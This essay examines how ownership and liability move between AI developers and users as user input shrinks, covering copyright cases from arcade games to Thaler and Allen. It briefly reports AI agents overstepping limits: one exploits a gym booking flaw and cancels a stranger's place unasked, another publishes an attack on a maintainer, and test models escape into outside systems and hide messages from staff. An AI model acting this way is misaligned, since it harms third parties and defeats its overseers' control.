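# How credit and blame pass between AI developers and users as the user does less

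## Who does what when a person uses an AI system

Courts ordinarily hold that what a person makes or breaks with a tool is that person's doing. A photographer owns the photograph although the camera formed the image, and a driver who backs into a fence pays for the damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this approach harder to apply, because a person can now get an essay, a working program or a completed purchase from a system by contributing one sentence, and sometimes less. Judges and legislators then have to decide who gets the credit and who takes the blame. They do so under copyright, product liability, agency and accident law, which developed separately and depend on different facts about what the user did.

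### A gym class in Melbourne

A small incident in April 2026 shows most of the people and systems that can be involved when a person uses AI. Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who works in the AI business, asked an AI agent to get him places in gym classes that filled quickly. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with little supervision of each step. Bird's ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and messaging apps, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported the incident on 10 August.

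The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* relays the fullest sequence from the ABC. Bird asked for a class. The agent booked it and found that a flaw in the gym's booking software also let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, and that "you've moved from #4 to #3 already". Bird told the agent to undo this, but it could not, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back. Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software company. The agent drafted an email and sent it to him for approval, and he answered, "Yeah, send it."

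Accounts differ on what Bird had asked for at the moment of the cancellation. Florian Roth, a security researcher, objected that the story is misleading because Bird explicitly asked to go to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get there. The Next Web points out that in the ABC's account, the first cancellation came before he asked. He asked before the cancellation according to the BBC's report, which survives in a repost as SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, as well as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Bird's own account does not settle the order. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he wrote that the bot "could" cancel other members' reservations, and did not mention asking to move up. According to the BBC, he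 has since deleted the post.

The agent's message is consistent with the cancellation coming before or after Bird's question, because the test it reported as finished could have run minutes before the question or seconds after it. The order affects what Bird contributed. If the question came first, he supplied the aim of jumping the queue and the agent supplied the means. If the cancellation came first, the agent removed a stranger when Bird had asked only for a class. Bird does not ask for anyone's removal in any account, and he says he never intended it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, wrote that the removal achieved what he had requested but in a way he "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026).

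Some caution is fair because the story rests largely on Bird's word and on the agent's messages as the ABC quoted them. Bird also sells AI products for a living, and Information Age reported that the most upvoted comment in one Reddit thread held this against him. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters.

### The parties

A developer is the company or person that trains an AI model or builds the software around it. The gym incident involved two developers who were not partners: Anthropic, which trained the model, and Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw. OpenClaw works with whichever model the user connects to it, and in April Anthropic stopped its own subscribers from using it because of the running costs. So it is not obvious which developer should have prevented the cancellation. Steinberger told Information Age that any software of this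 type could have done the same, and that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject such behaviour. On that view, restraint depends mainly on the model. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, put more emphasis on OpenClaw, which she said gives a model tools and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails". Durnas's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous* records that in February Steinberger was leaving for OpenAI and the project was becoming a foundation, so a person with a claim against the maker of the agent software might not have a large company to pursue, as they would with Anthropic.

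A deployer is a business that uses a developer's AI system in its own service or operations, such as a shop that answers its customers through a chatbot. The user is the person who gives the system an instruction or a task. These are often different people, but in this case Bird was both. The programmer Willison (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on the user's own device, and Bird used the agent directly, with no business in between. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* accordingly lists him as the deployer.

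The injured third party, the person at the head of the waiting list, had no agreement with any of these people, and nobody appears to have told them what happened. The responsibility of the company that ran the booking system is less clear, because the agent broke the company's rules but a flaw in the company's system let it do so. Andrew Kay, an engineer at the security firm Illumio, attributed the incident to the user's goal, the AI's autonomy and the weakness in the booking system. The agent itself cannot be held liable. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC. It is unsettled in Australia which of the people or companies involved would be liable.

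### How much the user puts in

User input means all the instructions, choices, supervision and correction a user contributes to a particular result. It ranges from nearly all of the work to none of it, and five points on that range cover most of the legal disputes.

1. Editing by hand. A columnist takes a chatbot's draft and rewrites it line by line until most of the sentences are her own.
2. Detailed prompting. An illustrator describes the subject, framing, light and colours of a picture, looks at what comes back, changes the description and runs it again, forty times over, without ever touching the image.
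3. A one-line request. Bird asks for a gym class.
4. A standing goal. A person gives an agent a general purpose and leaves it running. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. A volunteer maintainer turned the code down, and the agent published an attack on his character.
5. No user at all. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had asked them for anything.

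The lower steps are less distinct than the list suggests. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, presents the matplotlib attack as autonomous and describes people giving OpenClaw agents a starting personality, then leaving them to run with little oversight. But Willison (2026) noted that a person can easily prompt such a bot to do this while staying in full control of it. To an outsider, an agent pursuing a standing goal can look identical to one following a hidden instruction. The person behind the agent later came forward, but a victim cannot count on that.

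People are still involved at the bottom of the scale, where there is no user. OpenAI's agents left messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and when staff wiped the message board without knowing it existed, the agents had another one working within two days. Nobody directed any of this, but Axios observes of the year's breaches generally that humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. In a laboratory's own tests, those humans work for the developer, so the developer is the closest to the act. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and at first reported that its models had compromised three real organisations.

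An AI system can do a great deal of work with very little input from a person, and the results can be excellent. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after working through 650 failed ideas. The man overseeing the work said he had mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". He and Bird contributed fairly similar amounts of input, but he could take credit for a theorem, while Bird owed a stranger an apology.

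### Creative choice, control and foresight

A user who does less can lose at least three things, and can lose one without losing the others. The first is creative choice, the decisions that determine the actual words, lines or notes of a result. The second is control over actions, the power to approve, stop or reverse what the system does. The third is foresight, the ability to predict what the system will produce, including any harm.

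The illustrator who used forty prompts has lost much of her creative choice, because the system determines every line of the picture. She keeps almost complete control, because nobody else sees the picture unless she publishes it. Her foresight is only partial, since she knows roughly what she will get but perhaps not whether it will closely resemble another artist's work. Foresight can fail even at the top of the scale, where the columnist has chosen nearly every word but may still leave in a false statement from the draft that she had no reason to suspect.

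Bird's case was different. Booking a class involves no real creative choice, so he had none to lose, but his control varied from one action to the next. The agent needed his approval to send the email to the software company but not to make the cancellation. How much control a user has therefore depends heavily on where the software stops to ask, and only loosely on how much the user typed. ASD recommends that a human review and approve what agents do, particularly where other people may be affected. Graham Barlow, a writer at TechRadar, adds a line to every agent prompt telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible step without asking. That line helps only if the model follows it, whereas an approval step enforced by the software doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Both measures restore some control without making the user any more of an author.

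The security firm Aikido built an imitation gym with similar flaws, connected OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6 to it, and held ten conversations totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. TechRepublic reports that the agent got round the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, in five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another customer's reservation. The researchers never explicitly told it to exploit a flaw. These results make Bird's story easier to believe, and they suggest that developers can foresee such behaviour better than users can. A user who tried the agent once or twice would probably have seen no cancellation, while a company that tests a model thousands of times can expect to see such rare behaviour. Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic warned that the model could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, taking risky actions without first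 seeking permission.

However, ten runs is a small sample, and Aikido tested only one version of OpenClaw on one invented application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The researchers thought more reasoning would probably have produced more refusals. Users can also be expected to foresee more as risks are publicized. A person who lets an agent handle gym bookings after August 2026, with a government warning already published, can less easily claim to be surprised than Bird could in April.

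### The legal terms

Ownership is a right over a thing. The owner may use it, sell it and generally keep others from doing so. Liability is a duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying. Either can exist without the other. Publishing a text that nobody owns can still defame someone, and a company can be liable for a product that it sold years ago. Anyone may copy a picture that has no owner, but if nobody is liable for an injury, the injured person bears the loss.

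Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must normally show that a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of that general kind and guarded against it. Strict liability applies even to a defendant who took reasonable care. For example, a firm that blasts rock with explosives may have to pay for the neighbours' cracked walls even if it laid the charges carefully. The neighbours must still prove that the blasting cracked the walls.

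A person is directly liable for their own wrong and secondarily liable for someone else's. A trader who sells pirated films infringes copyright directly. The market's owner may be secondarily liable if they know about the sales and keep renting the trader a stall. Vicarious liability is a form of secondary liability based on a relationship, such as an employer's liability for what an employee does at work. Secondary liability generally requires a direct wrongdoer, and this requirement is hard to apply when software did the act.

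In agency law, a principal is the person an agent acts for and whom the agent can legally bind. If an employee who buys stock for a shop signs an order within her authority, the shop owes the money. An agent in this sense is a person or a company. An AI agent is neither, so courts have to decide how far these rules apply to it.

When the user contributes very little to a result, the credit and the blame may each move to the developer, stay with the user, or disappear, and they need not go the same way. Copyright depends mainly on creative choice, negligence on foresight, and agency law on whose behalf the agent was acting. A user who types a one-line request can make almost no creative choices and foresee only a little of the result, while the system still acts entirely on that user's behalf.

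## When the maker of a program owns what the program produces

The maker of a word processor has no claim to the novels people write with it. In a few US cases, though, developers have claimed a program's output because the user contributed so little. Courts have judged these claims by the lion's share test, under which a developer may own an output if the program did most of the creative work and the user's part was marginal. The developers lost all three leading cases, but the idea behind the test comes from earlier disputes over arcade games, which the game makers won.

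### Players and game makers

The Japanese company Konami developed Scramble, a coin-operated game in which the player flew a spaceship over mountains, missile bases and fuel depots. The player controlled the ship's speed and altitude, dropped bombs and fired lasers. Stern Electronics, which held the American rights, sold about 10,000 machines in two months. Omni Video Games then released a cheaper machine, also called Scramble, that looked and sounded almost identical.

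Omni accepted that Konami could have a copyright in its computer code, but argued that the display was neither original nor "fixed" (recorded in a stable form), because each player's decisions changed what appeared. If this argument had succeeded, Konami's copyright would have protected little, since a competitor could write different code that drew the same pictures. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the argument in *Stern Electronics, Inc. v. Kaufman* (1982) and upheld an order stopping Omni's sales. It held that the display could be copyrighted because many of the sights and sounds were the same in every game, whatever the player did. No player was claiming any rights, so the court did not have to decide who would own the recording of one unusually good game.

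A year later, in *Midway Mfg. Co. v. Artic International, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit directly addressed whether someone playing a video game is an author of what appears on the screen. Artic sold circuit boards that reproduced Midway's Pac-Man almost exactly. The judges thought playing was closer to changing channels on a television than to arranging the words of a dictionary into sentences. The player could only pick from a limited number of sequences stored in the machine, so the game "in effect writes the sentences and paints the painting for him".

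Neither court spent time on who had made the stored images, because in 1982 it was obvious. People working for the game companies had designed the spaceships and the ghosts, along with everything else the player did not contribute.

### The Bible code

The phrase "lion's share" entered the law through a dispute over Michael Drosnin's bestseller *The Bible Code*. The book described predictions supposedly hidden in the Hebrew Bible, which researchers find by reading letters at equal intervals. For example, the name "Yitzhak Rabin" appears once, with 4,772 letters between each letter and the next. In a grid with rows of that length, a phrase about an assassin crosses the name. Drosnin had bought a program that searched for such patterns and displayed them as grids. Its maker, Torah Soft, sued after he published about 100 of the grids in the book without its consent.

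In *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001), Drosnin and his publishers argued that he was the author of the grids because he had thought of the searches. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed. It found that the word or short phrase he typed in was too little to be original in itself, and that the software "does the lion's share of the work". Judge Shira Scheindlin contrasted this with computer art programs, whose users often supply "the lion's share of the creativity". She also held that the grids were fixed in the software because the same search always gave the same grid, even though the grids did not exist until someone ran a search.

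Torah Soft still lost because, after ruling out Drosnin as author, Scheindlin found nothing in the grids that Torah Soft's owner, Yochanan Spielberg, had created and that copyright could protect. The Bible is in the public domain. Spielberg had replaced a letter in each of God's names with a symbol, to comply with a religious rule against writing those names where someone will delete them, but that change was functional and his choice of symbols was trivial. Others had used the grid layout before him. His search algorithm was a method of operation, which copyright does not cover.

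The grids therefore had no owner. The defendants would still have won if Drosnin had been the author, so the passage that later courts quote did not affect the result.

### Steel drawings and actors' faces

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered the test in 2017, in *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc*. Design Data made a program for designing steel components. The user entered data about a structure, and the program applied building and engineering codes to produce drawings and three-dimensional models. Unigate, a Californian company, sold its clients drawings that a Chinese contractor had made with an unauthorised copy of the program. The lower court had held that US copyright law did not cover the contractor's copying in China, so Design Data tried to block the import of the drawings by claiming that its copyright in the program extended to them.

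The judges did not decide whether a program's copyright can extend to its output. They assumed that it can, and held that Design Data had offered no evidence that its program did the lion's share of the work or that the user's input was marginal. Court staff wrote in their summary, without qualification, that the copyright did not extend to the output, but the judges limited that conclusion to "these facts".

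The program in *Rearden*, MOVA Contour, was more impressive. It films an actor's face and turns the footage, frame by frame, into a three-dimensional model accurate to less than a millimetre, which a studio can use to animate another face. Rearden, which owned MOVA, sued Disney and other studios over films including *Beauty and the Beast* and *Deadpool*, alleging that their contractor had used the system without permission. Rearden claimed copyright in the models. It argued that the actors and directors had finished their work before the program began building the models, so comparisons with photographers and other artists did not apply.

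In *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it implausible that Rearden owned what its MOVA program produced. Judge Jon Tigar accepted that MOVA did a significant amount of work, but wrote that this could not be enough, "since all computer programs take inputs and turn them into outputs". Rearden had to allege that the program supplied the lion's share of the creativity, and its own complaints contradicted that. In them, Rearden described how every subtlety of Dan Stevens's performance carried through to the Beast, and how the model's cheeks bulged in exactly the shape of the performer's smile.

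The ruling made the test harder for developers to meet. Scheindlin had referred to the software's share of the work and an art program user's share of the creativity, without saying whether she meant the same thing by both. After *Rearden*, labour alone does not count, and a program can do nearly all of the labour without making any of the choices that copyright rewards. Tigar dismissed the claim based on the complaints, before any evidence about how MOVA worked, and left Rearden free to try again.

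Rearden also claimed the output in a separate suit about Thanos, the villain of two *Avengers* films, and Tigar dismissed that claim too. However, he wrote in *Rearden LLC et al. v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that copyright protection "includes a computer program's output" where the program does the lion's share of the work and the user's role is marginal. He cited *Design Data*, although the Ninth Circuit had only assumed this rule. A trial judge's statement does not bind other courts, and this one did not help Rearden. The company has got further by arguing that the contractor copied the program into a computer's memory each time it ran MOVA, a theory that does not require Rearden to own any output. In October 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025), the court dismissed one of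 Rearden's claims against Disney but let its vicarious infringement claim continue.

### The test step by step

No court has set out the test as a sequence, but a judge who followed these opinions would go through roughly four steps.

1. Identify the expression in the output, such as its words, lines, shapes or sounds, and leave aside facts, ideas and methods.
2. Trace that expression to the program or to the user. In *Rearden* the smile came from the actor, although the program built the model that displayed it.
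3. Decide whether the user's part was marginal. If it was not, the developer's claim fails, as it did in *Design Data* and *Rearden*.
4. Decide whether what remains is original enough to protect, which is where Torah Soft failed.

Suppose a greeting-card company's artists draw 200 birthday scenes, and a customer types in an age and receives one of them. The company passes every step of the lion's share test, but it would own the picture without that test because its artists drew it. Much the same is true of Scramble. The test matters only when a program produces something that nobody at the developer drew or wrote, and no developer in the leading cases has won on those facts.

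### The British rule on computer-generated works

British law can also give a developer ownership, but on different grounds. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works, which the Act defines as works with no human author. Under this section, the author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. A picture can therefore have an owner even if no person chose any of its lines. The claimant need only have arranged for the work to be created, and doesn't have to show, as an American developer must, that the program supplied the creative expression. Protection lasts 50 years from the making of the work, which is shorter than the usual term.

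The leading case, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, is again about an arcade game. Nova sued two rivals over its coin-operated pool game, and the English High Court decided the case in 2006. Mr Justice Kitchin held that the player was not an author of the images on the screen, because his input was not artistic and he had only played the game. To the extent that the images were computer-generated, their author was Nova's designer, who had devised how they looked, set the rules for generating each frame and written the program. Nova still lost because the rivals had taken only general ideas from its game, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2007.

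Nova's designer had done everything that might count as making arrangements, so Kitchin did not need to say which part mattered most. With an image generator, the developer trained the model, a deployer may have built and paid for the service, and the user typed the prompt. Each arranged something necessary, and *Nova* gives no method for choosing between them. The section also fits awkwardly with the requirement that a work be original, which courts normally judge by its author's own creative choices.

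Parliament may repeal the section before a court resolves any of this. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) followed a consultation that, according to the law firm Wiggin, produced minimal evidence that anyone actively uses this protection. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, on the copyright blog IPKat, interprets the government's position as keeping the section under review with a preference for removing it. Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial intelligence* adds that the government set no timetable, and that works people make with AI assistance would keep their present protection. Repeal would remove developers' clearest statutory claim to outputs in Britain, although Ireland and New Zealand have similar provisions.

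### Whether the doctrine fits generative models

Someone who types "a lighthouse in a storm" into an image generator contributes about as much as Drosnin did, and the generator produces at least as much of the result as Torah Soft's program did. Under the third step of the test, the generator's developer seems to have a strong claim to own the image.

The fourth step is the problem. In the arcade cases, the program's share of the creativity was also its designers' share, because people at the company had made the images that appeared. The developer of an image generator chooses the training data, model structure and training method, but nobody on its staff drew the lighthouse or decided where the waves would break. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann) explains that a model learns patterns from its training examples, often patterns of style or structure, and does not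 refer back to those examples when producing a picture. A court could find that the program did all the creative work but that none of the creativity came from a person at the developer, and US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), reprinted in CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a man who had developed and owned an image-making system could not get copyright in a picture it made. However, he had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, so the court did not consider whether his work as a developer made him the author.

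The older cases are also hard to apply for other reasons. Midway's players chose from a limited set of stored sequences, while a generative model can produce pictures that nobody at the developer has seen or imagined. Torah Soft's grids counted as fixed in the software because the same search always gave the same result. Image generators usually add some randomness, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time. But it would be strange for ownership to depend on randomness that a developer can often turn off.

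Developers have the strongest claim to own a system's output when the system leaves the user nothing to do. Lee and colleagues give two examples. This Person Does Not Exist is a website that shows a new artificial face each time the page is reloaded. Draw Things is an app that suggests a long, ready-made prompt describing an enchanted library in a flower garden, so the user only has to tap "Generate". They write that if anyone can claim authorship of these images, it is the creators of the apps, whom they compare to the makers of Scramble. The comparison is stronger for Draw Things, where a person at the developer presumably chose the library and the garden, than for the website, where no one chose anything about a particular face. It would be stronger still for a company that designed a cartoon bear and trained a model to draw only that bear, although that company, like the greeting-card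 company, would already own the bear.

Scholars debated who should own such outputs long before these systems existed. In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986), Pamela Samuelson favoured the user, because the user causes the output to exist and is well placed to publish it, while the developer has already earned its reward by selling or licensing the program. This argument rests on incentives, so it holds even if the user contributes little creatively. But a judge who finds no human authorship cannot award a copyright simply because it would be useful for someone to have one.

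In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo define an author as someone who conceives a work and controls its execution. In their view, a developer can therefore be the author when its program determines the creative content of the output and the user merely starts it. If the developer and the user each contribute something, but neither contributes enough and they did not collaborate, the output may have no author. Their approach explains the arcade cases well, but it gives much less support to the developer of a general-purpose model, who has no particular work in mind.

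Developers have mostly not claimed to own what their programs produce. Lee and colleagues observe that many providers have no interest in asserting copyright over outputs, and that courts often give weight to settled business practice when deciding who owns something. A claim could also hurt developers commercially. Few businesses would draft their advertising with a chatbot whose developer might own the result, and a developer that claimed to be the author of its outputs would find it harder to argue that the customer had made one that caused trouble.

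If the developer does not own the output, the user does not automatically own it either. A phrase such as "scary lighthouse" is too short to be original, and Lee and colleagues, like Ginsburg and Budiardjo, doubt that using it as a prompt adds enough to make the user an author. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Thanos prevails for now in VFX lawsuit against Disney* points out that two decisions came on the same day, 21 February 2023. Tigar rejected Rearden's claim because the directors had contributed too much, and the US Copyright Office refused to protect AI-generated images in a graphic novel because the user did not have enough control over them.

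## When neither developer nor user is the author

Stephen Thaler failed in 2023 to get copyright in a picture his own system had made. He appealed, and his case became the main American decision on whether an author has to be human. Thaler, a computer scientist, had both built and used the system, which he called the Creativity Machine, so he could have claimed authorship as its developer or as its user. Instead, he named the machine as the author of the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, on his application to the US Copyright Office. According to Mass Law Blog (2025), he claimed the copyright through his "ownership of the machine".

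### The human authorship rule

Under the human authorship rule, copyright protects only expression made by humans. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025), writing for a unanimous panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, applied the rule to AI. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at how the Act's other provisions treat authors. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) lists the provisions they relied on. For example, copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, an author's widow or widower can inherit certain rights, and a transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. The Copyright Office had also required a human author for years before Congress passed the current Act in 1976, and the judges inferred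 that Congress meant to keep the requirement. They did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so Congress may be free to change the rule.

Thaler argued that he should own the picture the way a company owns what its employees write. The court answered that a human must have made the work, whoever ends up owning it. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that the judges, like the trial court, did not consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had waived that argument by naming the machine as the author. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* points out that the court therefore left open whether someone who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output.

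Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. Knobbe Martens thinks the refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". That seems too strong, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could take up the question later. Still, every American court that has considered whether a non-human can be an author has rejected the idea, including courts faced with a monkey's photographs and a book supposedly dictated by celestial beings.

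### Prompts as instructions

Few users would disclaim any part in the result, as Thaler did. The more common question is how much a person has to contribute to be an author. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the most detailed official answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to qualify.

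The Copyright Office's reasoning depends on an old distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and expression, which copyright protects. A lighthouse in a storm is an idea, but a particular painting of one is expression. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how they are expressed. To demonstrate this, the Office asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system followed most of the request, but it also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and facial expression, and added a human hand that the Office hadn't asked for.

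Courts had drawn a similar line between people long before. One court held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program, because the programmers wrote it from her description. Another held that a man could be the author of a map produced by a printing firm, because he had assembled the material and directed the work in such detail that the printers only had to carry out his decisions. The Office thinks prompting is much closer to the first case, since the system has to make so many decisions of its own.

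In the Copyright Office's view, a user doesn't become the author of an AI system's output by revising the prompt many times. The Office compared this to "re-rolling the dice", because the user gets more chances at a good result but no more control over any one result. Approving an image doesn't make the user its author either. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Office's view that the result then "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". But the Office accepted that it might have to decide differently if prompts came to control the output closely, without the system filling in the gaps.

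The Office does accept some other contributions. A user can own creative edits to an image, or the arrangement of several images the user selected. In its February 2023 decision on the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office let Kris Kashtanova keep the copyright in the text and in the way text and pictures were combined, but not in the individual pictures. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the Office also expects some images to qualify when a user has selected regions and regenerated each one with a new prompt.

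A user's own material can also remain visible in the output. For a later image, *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and gave the drawing and a prompt to an AI system. The Office registered the result because the drawing's outline of the mask and placement of the stems and leaves were clearly recognisable in it. The registration did not cover the realistic lips and rosebuds or the lighting, which the system produced.

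In cases like these, applicants have to disclaim the AI's part by stating briefly that they do not claim it. By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works on these terms. In May 2026 its head, Shira Perlmutter, put the figure at more than 7,000 and promised further guidance on disclaimers later in the year (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his process. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged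 it again with another program.

Allen did not mention AI when he applied to register the picture, but the Office had seen the press coverage and asked him about it. He described his prompts in general terms, such as scene, tone, colours and period style, but refused to hand them over because this could be like "explaining a magic trick". An examiner agreed that he had added creative work of his own after Midjourney finished, and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen wanted to register the whole image, and he sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

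IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's argument. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that a work needs only a "minimal level of creativity", and Allen says his hundreds of deliberate choices easily meet that standard. He also relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Court accepted a photographer as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde although a camera had formed the image. He argues that artists have always used accidents and that the Copyright Office should not police their methods.

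The government's lawyers agree that using a machine doesn't rule out copyright. But they argue that the photographer in *Sarony* posed Wilde, chose the costume and arranged the light, whereas Allen asked for certain qualities and Midjourney determined what the image showed. They cite other people's prompts to show how loosely a prompt controls the image. A request for a "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four quite different rabbits, several with high ears and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney warned users that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce an image with a cake. The lawyers also found no indication that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the system handled the 624th.

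Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, when IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) expected the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough. The judge does not appear to have ruled as of early December. A win might also settle less than Allen hopes, because the judge is reviewing an agency's decision and, according to the government, could at most send the application back to the Office to reconsider.

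### Beijing's answer

A Chinese court has already credited a user for prompting. The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, which he posted online. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem without asking Li or including his watermark. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

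Li wrote about 150 prompt terms, many of them describing things he did not want in the picture. He also ordered the terms, set technical parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. The court found that these steps reflected his own aesthetic choices and judgment, and it treated the system as a tool. It ruled out the developer as the author because the developer made the tool but did not intend to create this picture or choose anything about it.

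The two countries' approaches differ, but so did the users' control over their images. Stable Diffusion lets a user fix the random starting point of an image, change a single term or setting, and see the effect. Li could therefore show the court how particular decisions had altered his picture. Allen, who kept his prompts secret, has given the Colorado court much less evidence of how his decisions affected his.

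Chinese courts have since ruled both for and against users. A court in Changshu protected a picture that its maker had produced with Midjourney and altered in Photoshop. But a court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, because the designer's prompts showed too little individual choice and the designer could not reproduce the process. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had kept no original records of making it and offered only a reconstruction. China has no general system of binding precedent, so *Li v. Liu* doesn't bind other courts. Still, these cases suggest that a Chinese user who wants copyright should save the prompts and drafts.

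### Whether effort should count

Labour alone earns no copyright, so someone who works on a picture for weeks can end up with no more than someone who typed a few words. This can seem unfair, but the Supreme Court rejected the same complaint in *Feist*, the case that Allen cites for its low standard of creativity. The company had put real work into its directory, but the Court held that labour was not enough and that an alphabetical list of names and numbers contained no original expression. Work that took little effort can still be protected if it is original, so a poet who writes four good lines in a minute owns them.

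The government goes further and treats Allen's 624 attempts as evidence against him, since a person in control of the result would not have needed so many. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because novelists also write many drafts and people don't usually take this as a sign that they lack control. Novelists differ from Allen, however, in that every draft consists of their own sentences.

Allen has a better argument if he relies on choice instead of effort. A photographer who takes 600 pictures of breaking waves and keeps one will own it, even though most of what makes it interesting is the wave itself. The usual reply is that the photographer was already the author of all 600 pictures before choosing between them, having decided where to stand and when to press the button. The copyright is still limited. In *Harney v. Sony*, an appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of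 a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. Choosing among things that someone or something else made is different, and Allen's lawyers conceded that picking one shell from a beach may not make a person its owner.

This reply is less convincing when each choice shapes the next set of images, as with Midjourney's variations feature. A user who repeats the process many times could steer a picture towards a composition they already had in mind. Steering may still not be enough, since gardeners also steer what grows and a court has refused copyright in a living garden. But a gardener cannot choose the shape of a single petal, whereas image models released since early 2025 let users request changes to an existing picture in plain English. The government said that Allen's case does not concern these models. A user who tells one to move the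 lighthouse to the left edge, narrow the tower and put a single lit window near the top has decided some of the expression. The Office's argument about gaps is hard to apply to those details, even if it still holds for the rest of the picture.

There are strong arguments against granting copyright for effort, but not against ever granting it for prompts. The Copyright Office's rule works well for Midjourney as it was in 2022, but will work less well as users become able to specify exactly what they want.

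### One lighthouse at four levels of input

Suppose four people each use an image generator to make a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. The table shows the result for each person under the Copyright Office's current approach.

| What the user does | What US copyright protects | What anyone may copy |
|---|---|---|
| Types "a lighthouse in a storm" | Nothing | The whole image |
| Rewrites a detailed prompt 300 times and picks the best result | Nothing in the image, though perhaps the wording of a long prompt | The whole image |
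| Uploads a pencil drawing of a lighthouse and asks for a realistic version | Whatever is still recognisable from the drawing, such as the outline of the tower and the position of the rocks | The colours, light and texture that the system added |
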